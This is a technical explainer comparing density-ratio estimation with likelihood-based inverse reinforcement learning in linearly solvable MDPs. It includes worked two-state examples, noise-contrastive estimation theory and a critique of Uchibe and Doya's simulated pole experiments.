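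Uchibe and Doya also tried a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the next state as a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on similar transitions in the sample. It cannot represent the two-peaked density that arises if random control pushes hard to the left or hard to the right. An observer who already knows p needs to estimate only π. If the observer sets p to 1, the problem becomes ordinary density estimation, and ratio methods don't help.

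Estimating each density separately can magnify errors. If the uncontrolled density at some transition is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the ratio doubles and the log ratio is too high by 0.69. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) gives a more general reason to estimate the ratio directly. The ratio is simpler to estimate than the two densities because many pairs of densities have the same ratio. In an LMDP, the ratio may also have a simpler shape. For a fixed start state, it is proportional to exp(γV(y)), so it is as smooth as the value function even if p is irregular.

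### Fitting the ratio by least squares

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, developed a direct method called *unconstrained least-squares importance fitting* (uLSIF). They wanted it for other tasks, such as detecting outliers and correcting for training data that differ from the data a program will later meet. Write z for a pair (x, y) and w(z) for π(z)/p(z). The method models w(z) as α·φ(z) and minimises the squared error averaged over the uncontrolled density,

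½∫[α·φ(z) − w(z)]² p(z)dz.

Expanding the square again removes the unknown function. In the term that contains both α and w, the product w(z)p(z) equals π(z), so the term is just an average over controlled pairs. With the same penalty on large weights, the objective is again ½αᵀHα − h·α + (λ/2)|α|², but H and h now come from different samples:

- H is the average of φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ over the uncontrolled pairs.
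- h is the average of φ(z) over the controlled pairs.

The solution is α = max(0, (H + λI)⁻¹h), where the maximum applies to each weight separately. An earlier version of the method constrained the weights to be non-negative during the minimisation. Kanamori and colleagues had a fast algorithm for that version but found it numerically unreliable, so they dropped the constraint and set negative weights to zero afterwards.

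The bell-shaped functions are centered on up to 100 randomly chosen points from the numerator's sample, here the controlled one, because the ratio tends to be large where those points are dense. Cross-validation sets the width of the functions and the penalty λ. It normally requires refitting the model many times with some data held out, but for uLSIF a formula gives the results of leaving out each point in turn with about as much computation as a single fit.

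In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, two functions are enough: one equals 1 when the next state is A, and the other when it is B. With unlimited data, H has 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and h is (0.711, 0.289). Without a penalty, the weights are 1.422 and 0.578, and their logarithms are the correct log ratios, 0.352 and −0.548. A penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers both logarithms by 0.18, so the inferred difference between A and B stays the same.

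The observer runs uLSIF once on the pairs and once on the start states alone, then subtracts the second log ratio from the first. uLSIF minimises error in the ratio rather than in its logarithm, so the same error matters more when the ratio is small. Overestimating a ratio of 2 by 0.05 raises its logarithm by 0.02, while overestimating a ratio of 0.1 by the same amount raises it by 0.41. Transitions that the agent avoids therefore tend to have the least accurate log ratios.

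### Turning a classifier into a ratio

Logistic regression estimates the logarithm directly. The observer mixes the two samples, labels each pair as controlled or uncontrolled, and trains a classifier to predict the label. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair z came from the controlled sample are

Pr(controlled|z)/Pr(uncontrolled|z) = (N_π/N_p) × π(z)/p(z).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

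ln[π(z)/p(z)] = log odds + ln(N_p/N_π).

If the classifier's log odds are f(z), its probability that z is controlled is 1/(1 + exp(−f(z))). Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels,

Σ ln(1 + exp(−f(z))) over controlled pairs + Σ ln(1 + exp(f(z))) over uncontrolled pairs,

plus a penalty on large weights. If f is a weighted sum of fixed functions, this objective is convex, so its minimum is easy to find numerically, although it has no formula like the one for uLSIF.

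The constant ln(N_p/N_π) is zero when the samples are equally large. Otherwise it appears in the log ratios for both pairs and start states, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one from the other. The training objective in Uchibe's paper divides the sum for each class by the size of that class, which gives both classes equal weight. The log odds then already equal the log ratio, and adding the constant, as the paper does, counts the sample sizes twice. This does not affect the reward or the value function, because the constant cancels from the classifier that estimates them. Both experiments also used equally large samples.

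An observer who leaves out the start-state term has to add the constant separately. Omitting the constant raises or lowers all rewards by the same amount, which matters only for an agent that sums undiscounted rewards until it reaches a terminal state.

In their 2017 application, Uchibe and Doya also use the *Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure* (KLIEP), which chooses the ratio so that its product with the uncontrolled density is as close as possible to the controlled density in KL divergence. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori had already shown that such ratio estimators are special cases of one framework, each minimising a *Bregman divergence* between the true and estimated ratios. This divergence measures error using the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and the choice of function determines which errors count most. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*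 (2025) uses the least-squares and logistic versions to estimate a reward for language models' responses.

### The two-stage method

In the 2014 patent filing, the observer first estimates the log ratio with any of these methods and then fits the reward and value function to it. Write L̂(x,y) for the estimated log ratio. The reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w_r, and the value function is another with weights w_V. The second stage minimises

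½Σ[r(x) + γV(y) − V(x) − L̂(x,y)]² + (λ_r/2)Σ|w_r| + (λ_V/2)|w_V|²,

where the first sum is over the controlled transitions. This is a regression with known inputs and outputs, so it requires neither p nor the normalising integral.

The regression can separate r from V because the next state y enters only through V. If two transitions start in nearly the same state and end in different ones, their log ratios differ by γ times the difference between the values of the end states. Once these comparisons have determined V, the part of the log ratio that depends on the start state gives r.

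The penalty on the absolute values of the reward weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of features that an experimenter can interpret. The penalty on the squared value weights keeps the calculation numerically stable. Cross-validation sets λ_r and λ_V, along with the width of the bell-shaped functions and γ.

The regression treats L̂ as if it were data, although some of the estimated log ratios are much more accurate than others. It also counts errors only on controlled transitions. The agent seldom moves into bad states, so those transitions have little weight in the fit, even if the uncontrolled sample contains many of them.

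### The one-stage method

The one-stage method builds the ratio identity into the classifier. The observer first trains a classifier on the start states alone, which gives log odds f(x). A second classifier then sorts the pairs, with log odds restricted to the form

f(x) + r(x) + γV(y) − V(x).

The start-state classifier stays fixed while the second classifier learns r and V. The learned r and V are the final estimates, so no separate regression is needed. The 2017 application describes this method with weighted sums of features, which Uchibe replaces with three neural networks, one each for f, r and V. The V network processes both x and y with the same weights, while the other two receive only x.

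With the one-stage method, the observer needs only functions of single states, whereas the two-stage method also requires functions of pairs of states. In the human pole task, a state has six numbers and a pair has twelve, so covering the pairs as densely as the states would take far more bell-shaped functions. On the simulated pole, Uchibe and Doya report computing times of about 2.5 minutes for the one-stage method and 4 to 9.5 minutes for versions of the two-stage method.

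The reward and value function can still use different features. In a navigation task, a robot with a camera had to approach a green object and ignore a red and a blue one. Uchibe and Doya described its state by eight numbers: the direction and apparent size of each object, and two camera angles. They built V from bell-shaped functions of the whole state, but let the reward depend only on the six numbers that describe the objects. This makes the reward easier to interpret, but it also rules out any reward that depends on the camera angles.

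An observer who doubts the LMDP model cannot apply the additivity test to this classifier, which can represent only log ratios that pass it.

### A worked example with counts

In the two-state world, the optimal agent moves to A with probability 0.711 from either state, so in the long run it spends 71.1% of its time there. A recording of 1,000 controlled transitions would contain about 711 that start in A and 289 that start in B. Suppose the observer also has 500 uncontrolled transitions, 125 for each of the four possible transitions. The table uses the expected counts, rounded to whole numbers.

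| Transition | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Log odds | Log odds minus start-state log odds | True log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 506 | 125 | 1.398 | 0.353 | 0.352 |
| A to B | 205 | 125 | 0.495 | −0.551 | −0.548 |
| B to A | 205 | 125 | 0.495 | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| B to B | 84 | 125 | −0.397 | −0.542 | −0.548 |

Each log odds in the fourth column is ln(controlled count / uncontrolled count), such as ln(506/125). The start-state log odds are ln(711/250) = 1.045 for A and ln(289/250) = 0.145 for B. There are twice as many controlled transitions as uncontrolled ones, which adds ln 2, or 0.693, to every log odds in the calculation, and the subtraction removes it.

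In the one-stage method, the observer fixes f(A) at 1.045 and f(B) at 0.145 and sets V(B) to 0, since the data do not determine the level of V. Maximising the likelihood of the 1,500 labels gives γV(A) = 0.899, so V(A) is 1.00. The estimated rewards are r(A) = 0.45 and r(B) = −0.55. Their difference is 1.00, the same as the difference between the true rewards of 0 and −1.

If the observer ignores the start-state term and sets f to zero, the estimate of V does not change, but the rewards differ by 1.90. The extra 0.90 is the difference between ln(0.711/0.5) and ln(0.289/0.5). The observer has counted the agent's preference for A twice, once because the agent moves to A and again because many of the recorded transitions start there.

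### The missing normalisation constraint

An estimated reward and value function imply a controlled density, p(y|x)exp(r(x) + γV(y) − V(x)). Its total probability over all next states is

exp(r(x) − V(x))∫p(y|x)exp(γV(y))dy = exp(r(x) − V(x))N(x),

which equals 1 exactly when V(x) = r(x) + ln N(x). This is the reduced Bellman equation, so an estimate that violates it also implies probabilities that do not add up to 1.

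OptV always satisfies this condition, because it divides by N(x) when it scores a candidate and then calculates the reward from the Bellman equation. The ratio methods estimate r and V as two separate functions, and neither of their objectives includes N. Their estimates generally violate the condition when data is finite, but satisfy it with unlimited data and functions flexible enough to represent the truth, because the estimated log ratio is then correct.

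Suppose an observer of the two-state world has 40 controlled and 40 uncontrolled transitions that start in A. Of the controlled transitions, 28 go to A and 12 to B. Of the uncontrolled ones, 16 happen to go to A and 24 to B. The estimated ratios are 28/16 = 1.75 and 12/24 = 0.5. Multiplying them by the true uncontrolled probabilities of 1/2 gives 0.875 and 0.25, which add up to 1.125. Multiplying them by the sample frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6 would give a total of 1, because the estimate is normalised against the sample instead of the actual system.

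In continuous spaces, even this weaker property holds only on average. KLIEP requires the estimated ratio to average 1 over the whole uncontrolled sample, and logistic regression with an unpenalised constant makes the predicted number of controlled pairs match the actual number. Each method imposes a single condition across all start states, while the Bellman equation imposes one at every state. The total probability can therefore be above 1 from some states and below 1 from others.

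In the example with 40 transitions, the error makes r(A) too high by ln 1.125, or about 0.12, compared with the reward that the Bellman equation would give for the same V. If the excess were the same at every state, it would change only the undetermined level of the reward, but an excess that varies between states distorts the inferred preferences.

An observer who knows p can repair this by keeping the estimated V and replacing r(x) with V(x) − ln N(x). The observer must then compute the normalising integral, but only once for each state of interest, after fitting, instead of at every update. Without p, the observer can still check for large violations by averaging exp(r(x) + γV(y) − V(x)) over the uncontrolled transitions that start in some region. The average should be close to 1.

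### What the ratio route saves and what it needs

The 2017 application compares the one-stage method with three likelihood methods: OptV, maximum-entropy IRL and relative-entropy IRL.

| Property | One-stage ratio method | OptV | Maximum entropy | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses single transitions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Solves the agent's control problem repeatedly | No | No | Yes | No |
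| Computes a normalising integral or partition function | No | Yes | Yes | Partially |
| Model-free, according to Uchibe and Doya | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The patent lists among the ratio method's advantages that it uses single transitions and doesn't require solving a forward control problem. These are advantages over maximum-entropy IRL, but OptV has them too. Unlike OptV, the ratio route requires neither the integral nor a formula for p.

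With any of these methods, a robot that uses the reward in a new environment must still solve a control problem to work out how to act. Osa and colleagues point out that a reward can apply under different dynamics, while a value function may only suit dynamics like those in which the observer learned it. An observer who wants to transfer an objective therefore needs an accurate estimate of r, which is the function the missing constraint makes less reliable.

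The drawback of the ratio route is that it needs the uncontrolled sample, which must meet several conditions. Its transitions must use the same state variables and time step as the controlled ones, since the pole moves further in 0.02 seconds than in 0.01. Kanamori and colleagues assume that the density in the denominator is positive everywhere, so the uncontrolled system must sometimes make every kind of transition that the agent makes. Where the samples hardly overlap, the estimates become unreliable. The transitions must also represent behaviour for which the agent incurs no penalty. Uchibe calls the dependence on this sample a major limitation of his method and writes that the estimated reward and value function "severely depend" on it.

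### How far the method is model-free

In reinforcement learning, a *model-free* method learns from samples without knowing or estimating how the environment responds to actions. Uchibe and Doya call the ratio method model-free because the observer does not need to know the dynamics in advance or model them explicitly. OIST's licensing page for the technology, *Robotic Control Using Direct Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same claim: "No need to know environmental dynamics".

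This is accurate in a narrow sense for the uLSIF and logistic versions, because neither represents π or p explicitly. It is less accurate for the versions that use LSCDE or a Gaussian process, because an estimate of p(y|x) is a model of how the system moves without control.

Even the logistic version needs data about the dynamics in place of a known model. Someone has to collect the uncontrolled sample, which shows how the system moves when no one steers it. An engineer can do this by sending random commands to a robot, but a biologist who films animals in the wild may never see one move without a purpose. The biologist would then have to assume something about p, as an observer with a model does.

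Uchibe's procedure for Atari tries a random action in every state that a person had reached, so the experimenter must be able to return the game to those states, not just passively record play. This is easy with a simulator, which is an executable model of the dynamics, but Uchibe acknowledges that it is not always possible in real applications. When it isn't, the observer has to estimate the start-state term from data.

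The contrast with OptV is also smaller than the label suggests, because an observer with an uncontrolled sample can estimate p from it and then run OptV, as Uchibe and Doya did in their own comparisons. The methods differ in how they use the sample. OptV needs to evaluate p(y|x), or draw many next states from it, at every observed start state. A typical sample from a continuous system contains only one next state for each start state, so OptV needs a model of p. The logistic method can use the isolated transitions directly because it relies on the smoothness of r, V and the start-state ratio to connect them.

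## Is ratio estimation a substitute for likelihood?

Logistic regression also maximises a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of the labels "controlled" and "uncontrolled", which record the sample each pair (x, y) came from, given the pairs themselves. OptV maximises the likelihood of the observed next states given the start states.

This difference determines whether the normalising integral has to be computed. Take transitions that all start in one state x, and write the modelled log ratio as γV(y) + c, where c is free. Apart from terms in p, the log-likelihood of the controlled transitions is the sum of γV(yᵢ) + c, which grows without limit as c increases. OptV must therefore compute the integral to set c to −ln N(x). In the label likelihood, a higher c makes the label "controlled" more probable for every pair, including the uncontrolled ones. The errors on those pairs limit c, so the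 classifier can estimate it like any other unknown. In the two-state world with V(B) set to 0, the best c with unlimited data is −0.548, which equals −ln N.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

An *unnormalised* model gives the shape of a density but not the constant that makes it integrate to 1. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposes fitting such models with a classifier. The analyst adds a free constant c to the logarithm of the unnormalised density, draws artificial data, the noise, from a density with a known formula, and trains a logistic classifier to distinguish the real data from the noise. Apart from a constant determined by the sample sizes, the classifier's log odds are the modelled log density minus the log density of the noise, so training the classifier fits the model and c together.

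Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, prove that with infinite data and a fully flexible model, the best fit is the true density. It integrates to 1 even though nothing in the objective requires this. For a model with finitely many parameters, they assume that the samples are independent and that the model contains the true density. The estimates then converge to the true parameters under three conditions:

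- The noise density is positive wherever the data density is positive.
- As the samples grow, the objective approaches its expected value uniformly over all parameter values.
- Every small change in the parameters changes the modelled log density somewhere in the data. Formally, a matrix built from the gradients of the log density has full rank.

The one-stage ratio method has the same structure:

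| Noise-contrastive estimation | Transition problem |
|---|---|
| Data | Controlled pairs (x, y) |
| Noise | Uncontrolled pairs (x, y) |
| Unnormalised model | p(y\|x)exp(γV(y)) |
| Constant c | r(x) − V(x), a separate constant for each start state |
| Log density of data minus log density of noise | ln[π(x)/p(x)] + r(x) + γV(y) − V(x) |

Ordinary noise-contrastive estimation requires a formula for the noise density. Here p is a factor of both the model and the noise density, so it cancels in their ratio, and the observer needs only samples from p.

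The first condition holds for next states in an LMDP, because π is zero wherever p is zero, but the uncontrolled sample must also cover the agent's start states. The third condition fails until the observer fixes the value of V at one state, which removes the undetermined constant. Even then, it fails if some states are unlinked, like the rooms on the watchman's two floors. For a physical pole, whose angles are only weakly linked, the third condition holds, but the inferred preferences between distant angles have a very large variance.

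The assumption that the model contains the truth is also stronger than it looks, because the functions chosen for r and V must be able to represent −ln N(x) at every start state. OptV computes this term, so it only needs suitable functions for V.

### What the missing integral costs

Suppose an observer of the two-state world has N_π controlled and N_p uncontrolled transitions, all starting in A, and wants to estimate γ[V(A) − V(B)]. If the observer knows p, OptV's estimate has variance of about 4.87/N_π. The classifier's estimate has variance 4.87/N_π + 4/N_p, because chance variation in the uncontrolled sample adds to the error.

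With 1,000 controlled transitions, OptV therefore estimates the value difference between A and B with a standard error of 0.078. The classifier's standard error is 0.105 with 1,000 uncontrolled transitions and 0.081 with 10,000. Giving the classifier the exact N only reduces the 0.105 to 0.101.

An observer who doesn't know p can still run OptV with the frequencies from the uncontrolled sample. The result is identical to the classifier's because both methods calculate the same expression from the same four counts. In this example, OptV's advantage comes entirely from knowing p.

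Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove the general version of this pattern. For a normalised model, the estimator's variance approaches that of maximum likelihood as the ratio of noise points to data points, k, grows, whatever the noise density. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance is 1 + 1/k times the maximum-likelihood variance, which is a factor of 2 when k = 1 and 1.1 when k = 10.

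Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018), in *Noise contrastive estimation*, prove that when the data are fixed and the noise sample grows, the estimate converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate for those data. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of noise points. The result also holds when the noise comes from a Markov chain whose long-run averages match the noise density. This suggests that consecutive transitions from one long uncontrolled recording can serve as noise.

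For transitions, the limit is OptV itself. Suppose there are finitely many states and both r and V can take any value at each of them. As the uncontrolled sample grows, the log-likelihood of the labels approaches, apart from terms that do not involve r or V,

Σᵢ [r(xᵢ) + γV(yᵢ) − V(xᵢ)] − Σₓ b(x)exp(r(x) − V(x))N(x),

where b(x) is the number of controlled transitions that start in x. Maximising over r(x) makes exp(r(x) − V(x))N(x) equal to 1, which is the reduced Bellman equation. What remains is −J(V) plus a constant, where J is the quantity that OptV minimises. A large enough uncontrolled sample thus enforces the constraint that the classifier's objective omits. If r is a weighted sum of too few features, however, it may be unable to satisfy the Bellman equation at every state, and the two methods can disagree even in the limit.

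The likelihood approach can also use an approximation, *contrastive divergence*, which estimates the gradient of the likelihood from a few steps of a random sampler started at the data, instead of running the sampler until it converges. *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (2025) proves that this method can achieve nearly the lowest possible variance if the log density is linear in the parameters. OptV with fixed features has this form, but the theorem covers a single density, not a separate one for each start state.

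### When the density models are right, and when they are wrong

Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010), in *Theoretical Analysis of Density Ratio Estimation*, compare three ways of estimating a ratio:

- estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other
- training a logistic classifier
- fitting the ratio directly by minimising a KL divergence, as KLIEP does.

They first assume that both densities belong to a known exponential family, meaning that the log density is linear in the parameters apart from its normalising term. Under this assumption, separate estimation has the smallest error, logistic regression the next smallest, and the direct fit the largest.

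In the continuous-motion model, for example, control shifts the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose the observer knows that the standard deviation is 1, has n next states from each sample, and wants to estimate the slope of the log ratio, which equals the distance between the means. For large n, the variance of each estimate is the number in the table divided by n.

| Distance between the means | Separate densities | Logistic regression | Direct KL fit |
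|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 7.52 | 274 |

In the simulated pole, a torque of 10 newton-metres shifts the mean by only a quarter of a standard deviation, so the three methods are almost equally accurate. The differences are large when control has a strong effect within one step. If the observer also knows the uncontrolled mean, the variance for separate densities falls to 1.00/n. The other two methods, as described, do not use the known mean.

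Riou-Durand and Chopin's work supports ranking logistic regression above the direct fit. They compare noise-contrastive estimation with Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, which replaces the normalising integral with an average over noise points. Monte Carlo maximum likelihood has the same objective as KLIEP if the log ratio is linear in the parameters. They prove that, with independent noise points, the classifier's variance is never larger than that of Monte Carlo maximum likelihood. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) finds that the logistic loss has the smallest asymptotic variance in a family of losses. Both comparisons assume that the model is correct, which Riou-Durand and Chopin caution is rarely true in practice.

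Kanamori and colleagues also prove that the direct KL fit is better than the other two methods when the model assumption is violated. They therefore call it the most promising choice when no exact model is available. Logistic regression, which Uchibe uses, is not the best of the three methods either when the assumption holds or when it is violated.

The error in the estimate depends on which model is wrong. Suppose a random controller pushes hard to the left or to the right, so the uncontrolled next state follows an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's γV rises by 0.5 per unit. An observer who fits one normal distribution to the controlled sample and another to the uncontrolled sample gets a log ratio with a slope of 1.10 at −2 and 0.41 at 2. A classifier with linear log odds recovers the slope of 0.5 with enough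 data, because it only needs the right model of the ratio.

If the model of the ratio is also wrong, the two methods produce different approximations. With enough data, the direct fit finds the candidate with the smallest KL divergence, but that candidate does not necessarily give the most accurate reward.

### Vapnik's principle

Advocates of ratio methods often cite a principle from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, which the lecture slides *Density Ratio Estimation* state as advice not to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. Estimating both densities is more general than estimating their ratio, because many pairs of densities share one ratio. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, add that estimating the two densities and then dividing them does not perform well in practice.

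Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, give strong theoretical support for estimating the ratio directly. Their estimator requires the ratio to be smooth but not the densities, and it converges at the best possible rate over a class of problems in which no method can estimate the individual densities consistently. To prove that the densities can't be estimated, they take two identical densities and add the same narrow spike and compensating dip to both. For any sample size, the spike can be made too narrow to detect from the data while its height stays fixed, so the error in the density at the spike never disappears. The ratio is 1 with or without the spike. Their result suits LMDPs, where a smooth value function makes the ratio smooth in the next state even if p is irregular.

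Holzmann and Meister's rate also shows how hard the general problem remains. For a ratio with two degrees of smoothness in d dimensions, the squared error shrinks as n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the size of the smaller sample. A pair of states in the human pole task has 12 numbers, so halving the squared error takes 16 times as much data. The one-stage method uses only functions of single states, which have six numbers each, so if the rate carried over to it, halving the squared error would take about 5.7 times as much data.

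The principle has clear counterexamples. Holzmann and Meister point out that if the denominator is known and constant, as when an observer sets p to 1, estimating the ratio is exactly as hard as estimating a density. The ranking by Kanamori and colleagues is another, since when the analyst knows the right family of densities, solving the more general problem gives the smaller error.

A ratio can also be unbounded even when both densities are easy to estimate. If the controlled next state is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and the uncontrolled one is normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of the first density to the second is ½exp(3y²/8), where y is the distance from the mean. This already exceeds 200 at y = 4. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) notes that theories which assume a bounded ratio can exclude relevant cases like this.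 *Estimating the Density Ratio Between Distributions with High Discrepancy* reports that, in practice, classifiers also estimate ratios poorly when the two densities are far apart.

Vapnik's principle is therefore sound advice for an observer with little reliable knowledge of p, but it gives no reason to ignore p if the observer already knows it.

### Choosing the noise

The best noise need not resemble the data, although analysts often assume it should because a harder classification task would force the classifier to learn more. In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) fixed the total number of data and noise points and looked for the noise that minimises the asymptotic error. For estimating the variance of a normal distribution from equally large samples, the best normal noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.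 When they allowed noise of any shape, the best noise was concentrated where the data density is high and changes most with the unknown parameter, and it was not normal. The best proportion of noise was usually below half, but exactly half when the noise had the same distribution as the data.

The two-state example agrees with these findings. With equal samples of size n, the estimate of γ[V(A) − V(B)] has a variance of 8.87/n when noise is drawn from p. An observer who knew p could instead draw noise from the controlled distribution and correct for the difference, but the variance would rise to 9.73/n, twice that of OptV. If noise comes from p and the total number of transitions is fixed, the variance is lowest when 47.6% of them are uncontrolled.

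Ratio estimation usually allows less freedom in choosing the noise than ordinary noise-contrastive estimation, because the uncontrolled density p(y|x) serves as the noise and also defines the zero point of control cost. Noise with a lower variance doesn't help if it changes the meaning of the inferred reward. An observer who knows p can separate the two roles by drawing next states from another density q(y|x) and adding the known term ln[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] to the classifier's log odds. An observer who doesn't know p can still choose how many uncontrolled transitions to collect and where they start.

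*Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) describes a variant by Ceylan and Gutmann that generates each noise point from an observed data point, because good noise is hard to choose in advance. Uchibe's Atari procedure is similar in that it takes a random action from each state a player reached.

Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki (2018), in *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance*, found that estimating the noise density's parameters from the noise sample can reduce the variance, even if the analyst knows their true values. This could help an observer who models π directly, but it does not help one who fits r and V through the ratio identity, where p has already cancelled.

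All these variance results apply to large samples. The review *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) reports that for finite samples and particular noise densities, other estimators can do better than noise-contrastive estimation.

### What the observer knows about p

Some recent methods estimate a density ratio from a single sample. Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study the ratio of a joint density to the product of its marginals, which requires only pairs drawn from the joint density. They prove that regularised versions of a least-squares method achieve the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the joint density is symmetric and bounded away from zero.

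For transitions, that ratio compares π(y|x) with the overall frequency of y under control, not with p(y|x). In the two-state world the next state does not depend on the current one, so this ratio is 1 for every transition and contains no information about the agent's preference for A. The method therefore can't substitute for knowing p or having an uncontrolled sample.

| What the observer knows about p | Route that theory favours | Reason |
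|---|---|---|
| The exact density, with an integral that is easy to compute | Likelihood | It has the lowest asymptotic variance if the model of V is right, and the classifier does not use the formula for p. |
| The exact density, with an integral that is too costly | Ratio, with a large simulated uncontrolled sample | The estimate approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate as the sample grows. Contrastive divergence is an alternative. |
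| An uncontrolled sample and a reliable parametric family for both densities | Likelihood, with p estimated from the sample | Separate density estimates have the smallest error when the family is right. |
| An uncontrolled sample but no reliable family | Ratio | The ratio can be smooth and easy to estimate even if p is not. Logistic regression suits a reliable model of r and V, and a direct KL fit is safer otherwise. |
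| Only an assumption that p is uniform | Likelihood | Estimating the ratio is the same problem as estimating π. |
| Nothing, and no uncontrolled sample | Neither | Controlled transitions alone do not determine p, so they do not determine the reward. |

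## Experiments that compare the two routes

The clearest way to compare the two routes is to simulate an agent with a known reward, apply both to its behaviour and see which recovers the reward more accurately. Uchibe and Doya did this with their simulated pole in *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*. Most later experiments either have no known reward to check against or use a different likelihood method for the comparison.

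### A simulated pole with a known reward

The agent's task was to keep the pole upright. Write θ for the pole's angle from upright and v for its angular speed. The agent had one of three rewards:

- cos θ − 1
- −(θ² + 0.2v²)
- exp(−½(θ² + 0.2v²)) − 1.

All three reach their maximum of zero when the pole is upright and still. The uncontrolled transitions came from random torques, drawn from either a normal distribution or a mixture of normals. Uchibe and Doya chose the transitions' start states in two ways. In some runs, they drew them uniformly from the whole state space for both samples. In others, they let the controlled and uncontrolled poles move from the same starting point and picked transitions at random from the resulting trajectories, so the two samples had different start states. Each sample contained 300 transitions.

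The experiments compared four versions of the two-stage ratio method with two versions of OptV, which takes the likelihood route. Two of the ratio versions estimated the controlled and uncontrolled densities separately, with LSCDE or a Gaussian process, and the other two estimated ratios directly, with uLSIF or logistic regression. The OptV versions estimated p with LSCDE or a Gaussian process and used Metropolis–Hastings samples to approximate the gradient of the normalising integral.

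The three rewards, two kinds of random torque and two sampling schemes allow twelve combinations, and the published results appear in four panels. In all four panels, the four ratio methods recovered the reward more accurately than either version of OptV. Logistic regression did best, but not significantly better than LSCDE or uLSIF. The Gaussian-process ratio method became much less accurate when the random torques came from a mixture, which it cannot represent.

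LSCDE did well even though it estimates both densities and then divides them, contrary to Vapnik's principle. It also used the same kind of density estimate as one version of OptV. OptV's poor results therefore cannot be due only to densities being harder to estimate than ratios. The sampled integral, or fitting the value function before the reward, probably contributed.

A weakness of the accuracy measure is that it depends heavily on the few test states near upright. The patent's formula divides the squared error at each test state by the square of the true cost there and adds up the results. For the first reward, the true cost is 2 when the pole hangs straight down but only 0.0038 when it is 5 degrees from upright, so an error of 0.01 adds 0.000025 to the total in the first case and 6.9 in the second. The score also depends on the undetermined level of the estimated reward. Uchibe and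 Doya's convention of setting the lowest cost to zero would match the level of all three true rewards, but an error in the estimated minimum would then shift the reward everywhere.

### How cross-validation found the discount factor

The observer in this experiment did not know γ and selected it by cross-validation from nine candidates between 0.63 and 1, together with the widths of the bell-shaped functions and the penalty strengths. With the other settings at their best values, every method had its lowest error on held-out data at the true γ of about 0.94.

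This is surprising, because a wrong discount factor can explain the same behaviour if the reward absorbs part of the value function. A reward that depended only on the pole's angle could not absorb it, but Uchibe and Doya built the reward and the value function from the same bell-shaped functions, so only the penalties on the weights could favour one candidate discount factor over another.

The penalty on the absolute values of the reward weights favours rewards built from a few functions, and adding part of V to the reward usually requires more functions. If the assumed discount factor is too low, the value function must also grow, which increases the penalty on its weights. Cross-validation therefore selected the discount factor that allowed the simplest explanation, which in this simulation was the true one. The same procedure could select the wrong discount factor for an agent with a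 complicated reward.

The choice of candidates also helped, because the true value was one of the nine and its nearest neighbours were 0.89 and 1. The experiment shows that the procedure can distinguish these values, but not that it can estimate γ to two decimal places.

### Conditions that favoured the ratio methods

Uchibe and Doya had a formula for the uncontrolled density p but did not give it to OptV. With it, OptV could have computed each one-dimensional integral accurately on a small grid, as OptVA did in 2010. The comparison is therefore relevant to an observer who has only samples from p. It does not show how the ratio methods would compare with OptV when the observer knows p, which is where theory favours the likelihood route.

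The simulated agent followed the optimal controlled density of an LMDP, as both routes assume. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it doesn't test either route with a mistaken model of the agent. The agent was only approximately optimal, however, because Uchibe and Doya approximated its value function with a weighted sum of features and used Metropolis–Hastings to evaluate the integral.

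A sample of 300 transitions is small for a system this noisy. For a torque of 10 newton-metres, the log ratio averages about 0.03 per transition, with a standard error of 0.014 over the whole sample, which is only modest evidence that the torque exists. The results therefore depend strongly on the penalties and on how well each method handles noise. A larger sample might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

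The inventors also had a commercial interest in the result, and patents do not go through scientific peer review. The closest peer-reviewed work is Uchibe and Doya's 2014 conference paper, but its method requires data on the agent's actions. No independent group appears to have replicated the comparison with OptV on state transitions.

### Later tests on the pole

Uchibe (2016) reports a second comparison with OptV in *Forward and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based on Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, a tutorial article in the journal of the Japanese Neural Network Society. The observer saw the torques this time, and the ratio methods compared the agent's policy with a random one. A different reinforcement-learning algorithm produced the demonstrations, which started with the pole hanging down and ended with it upright.

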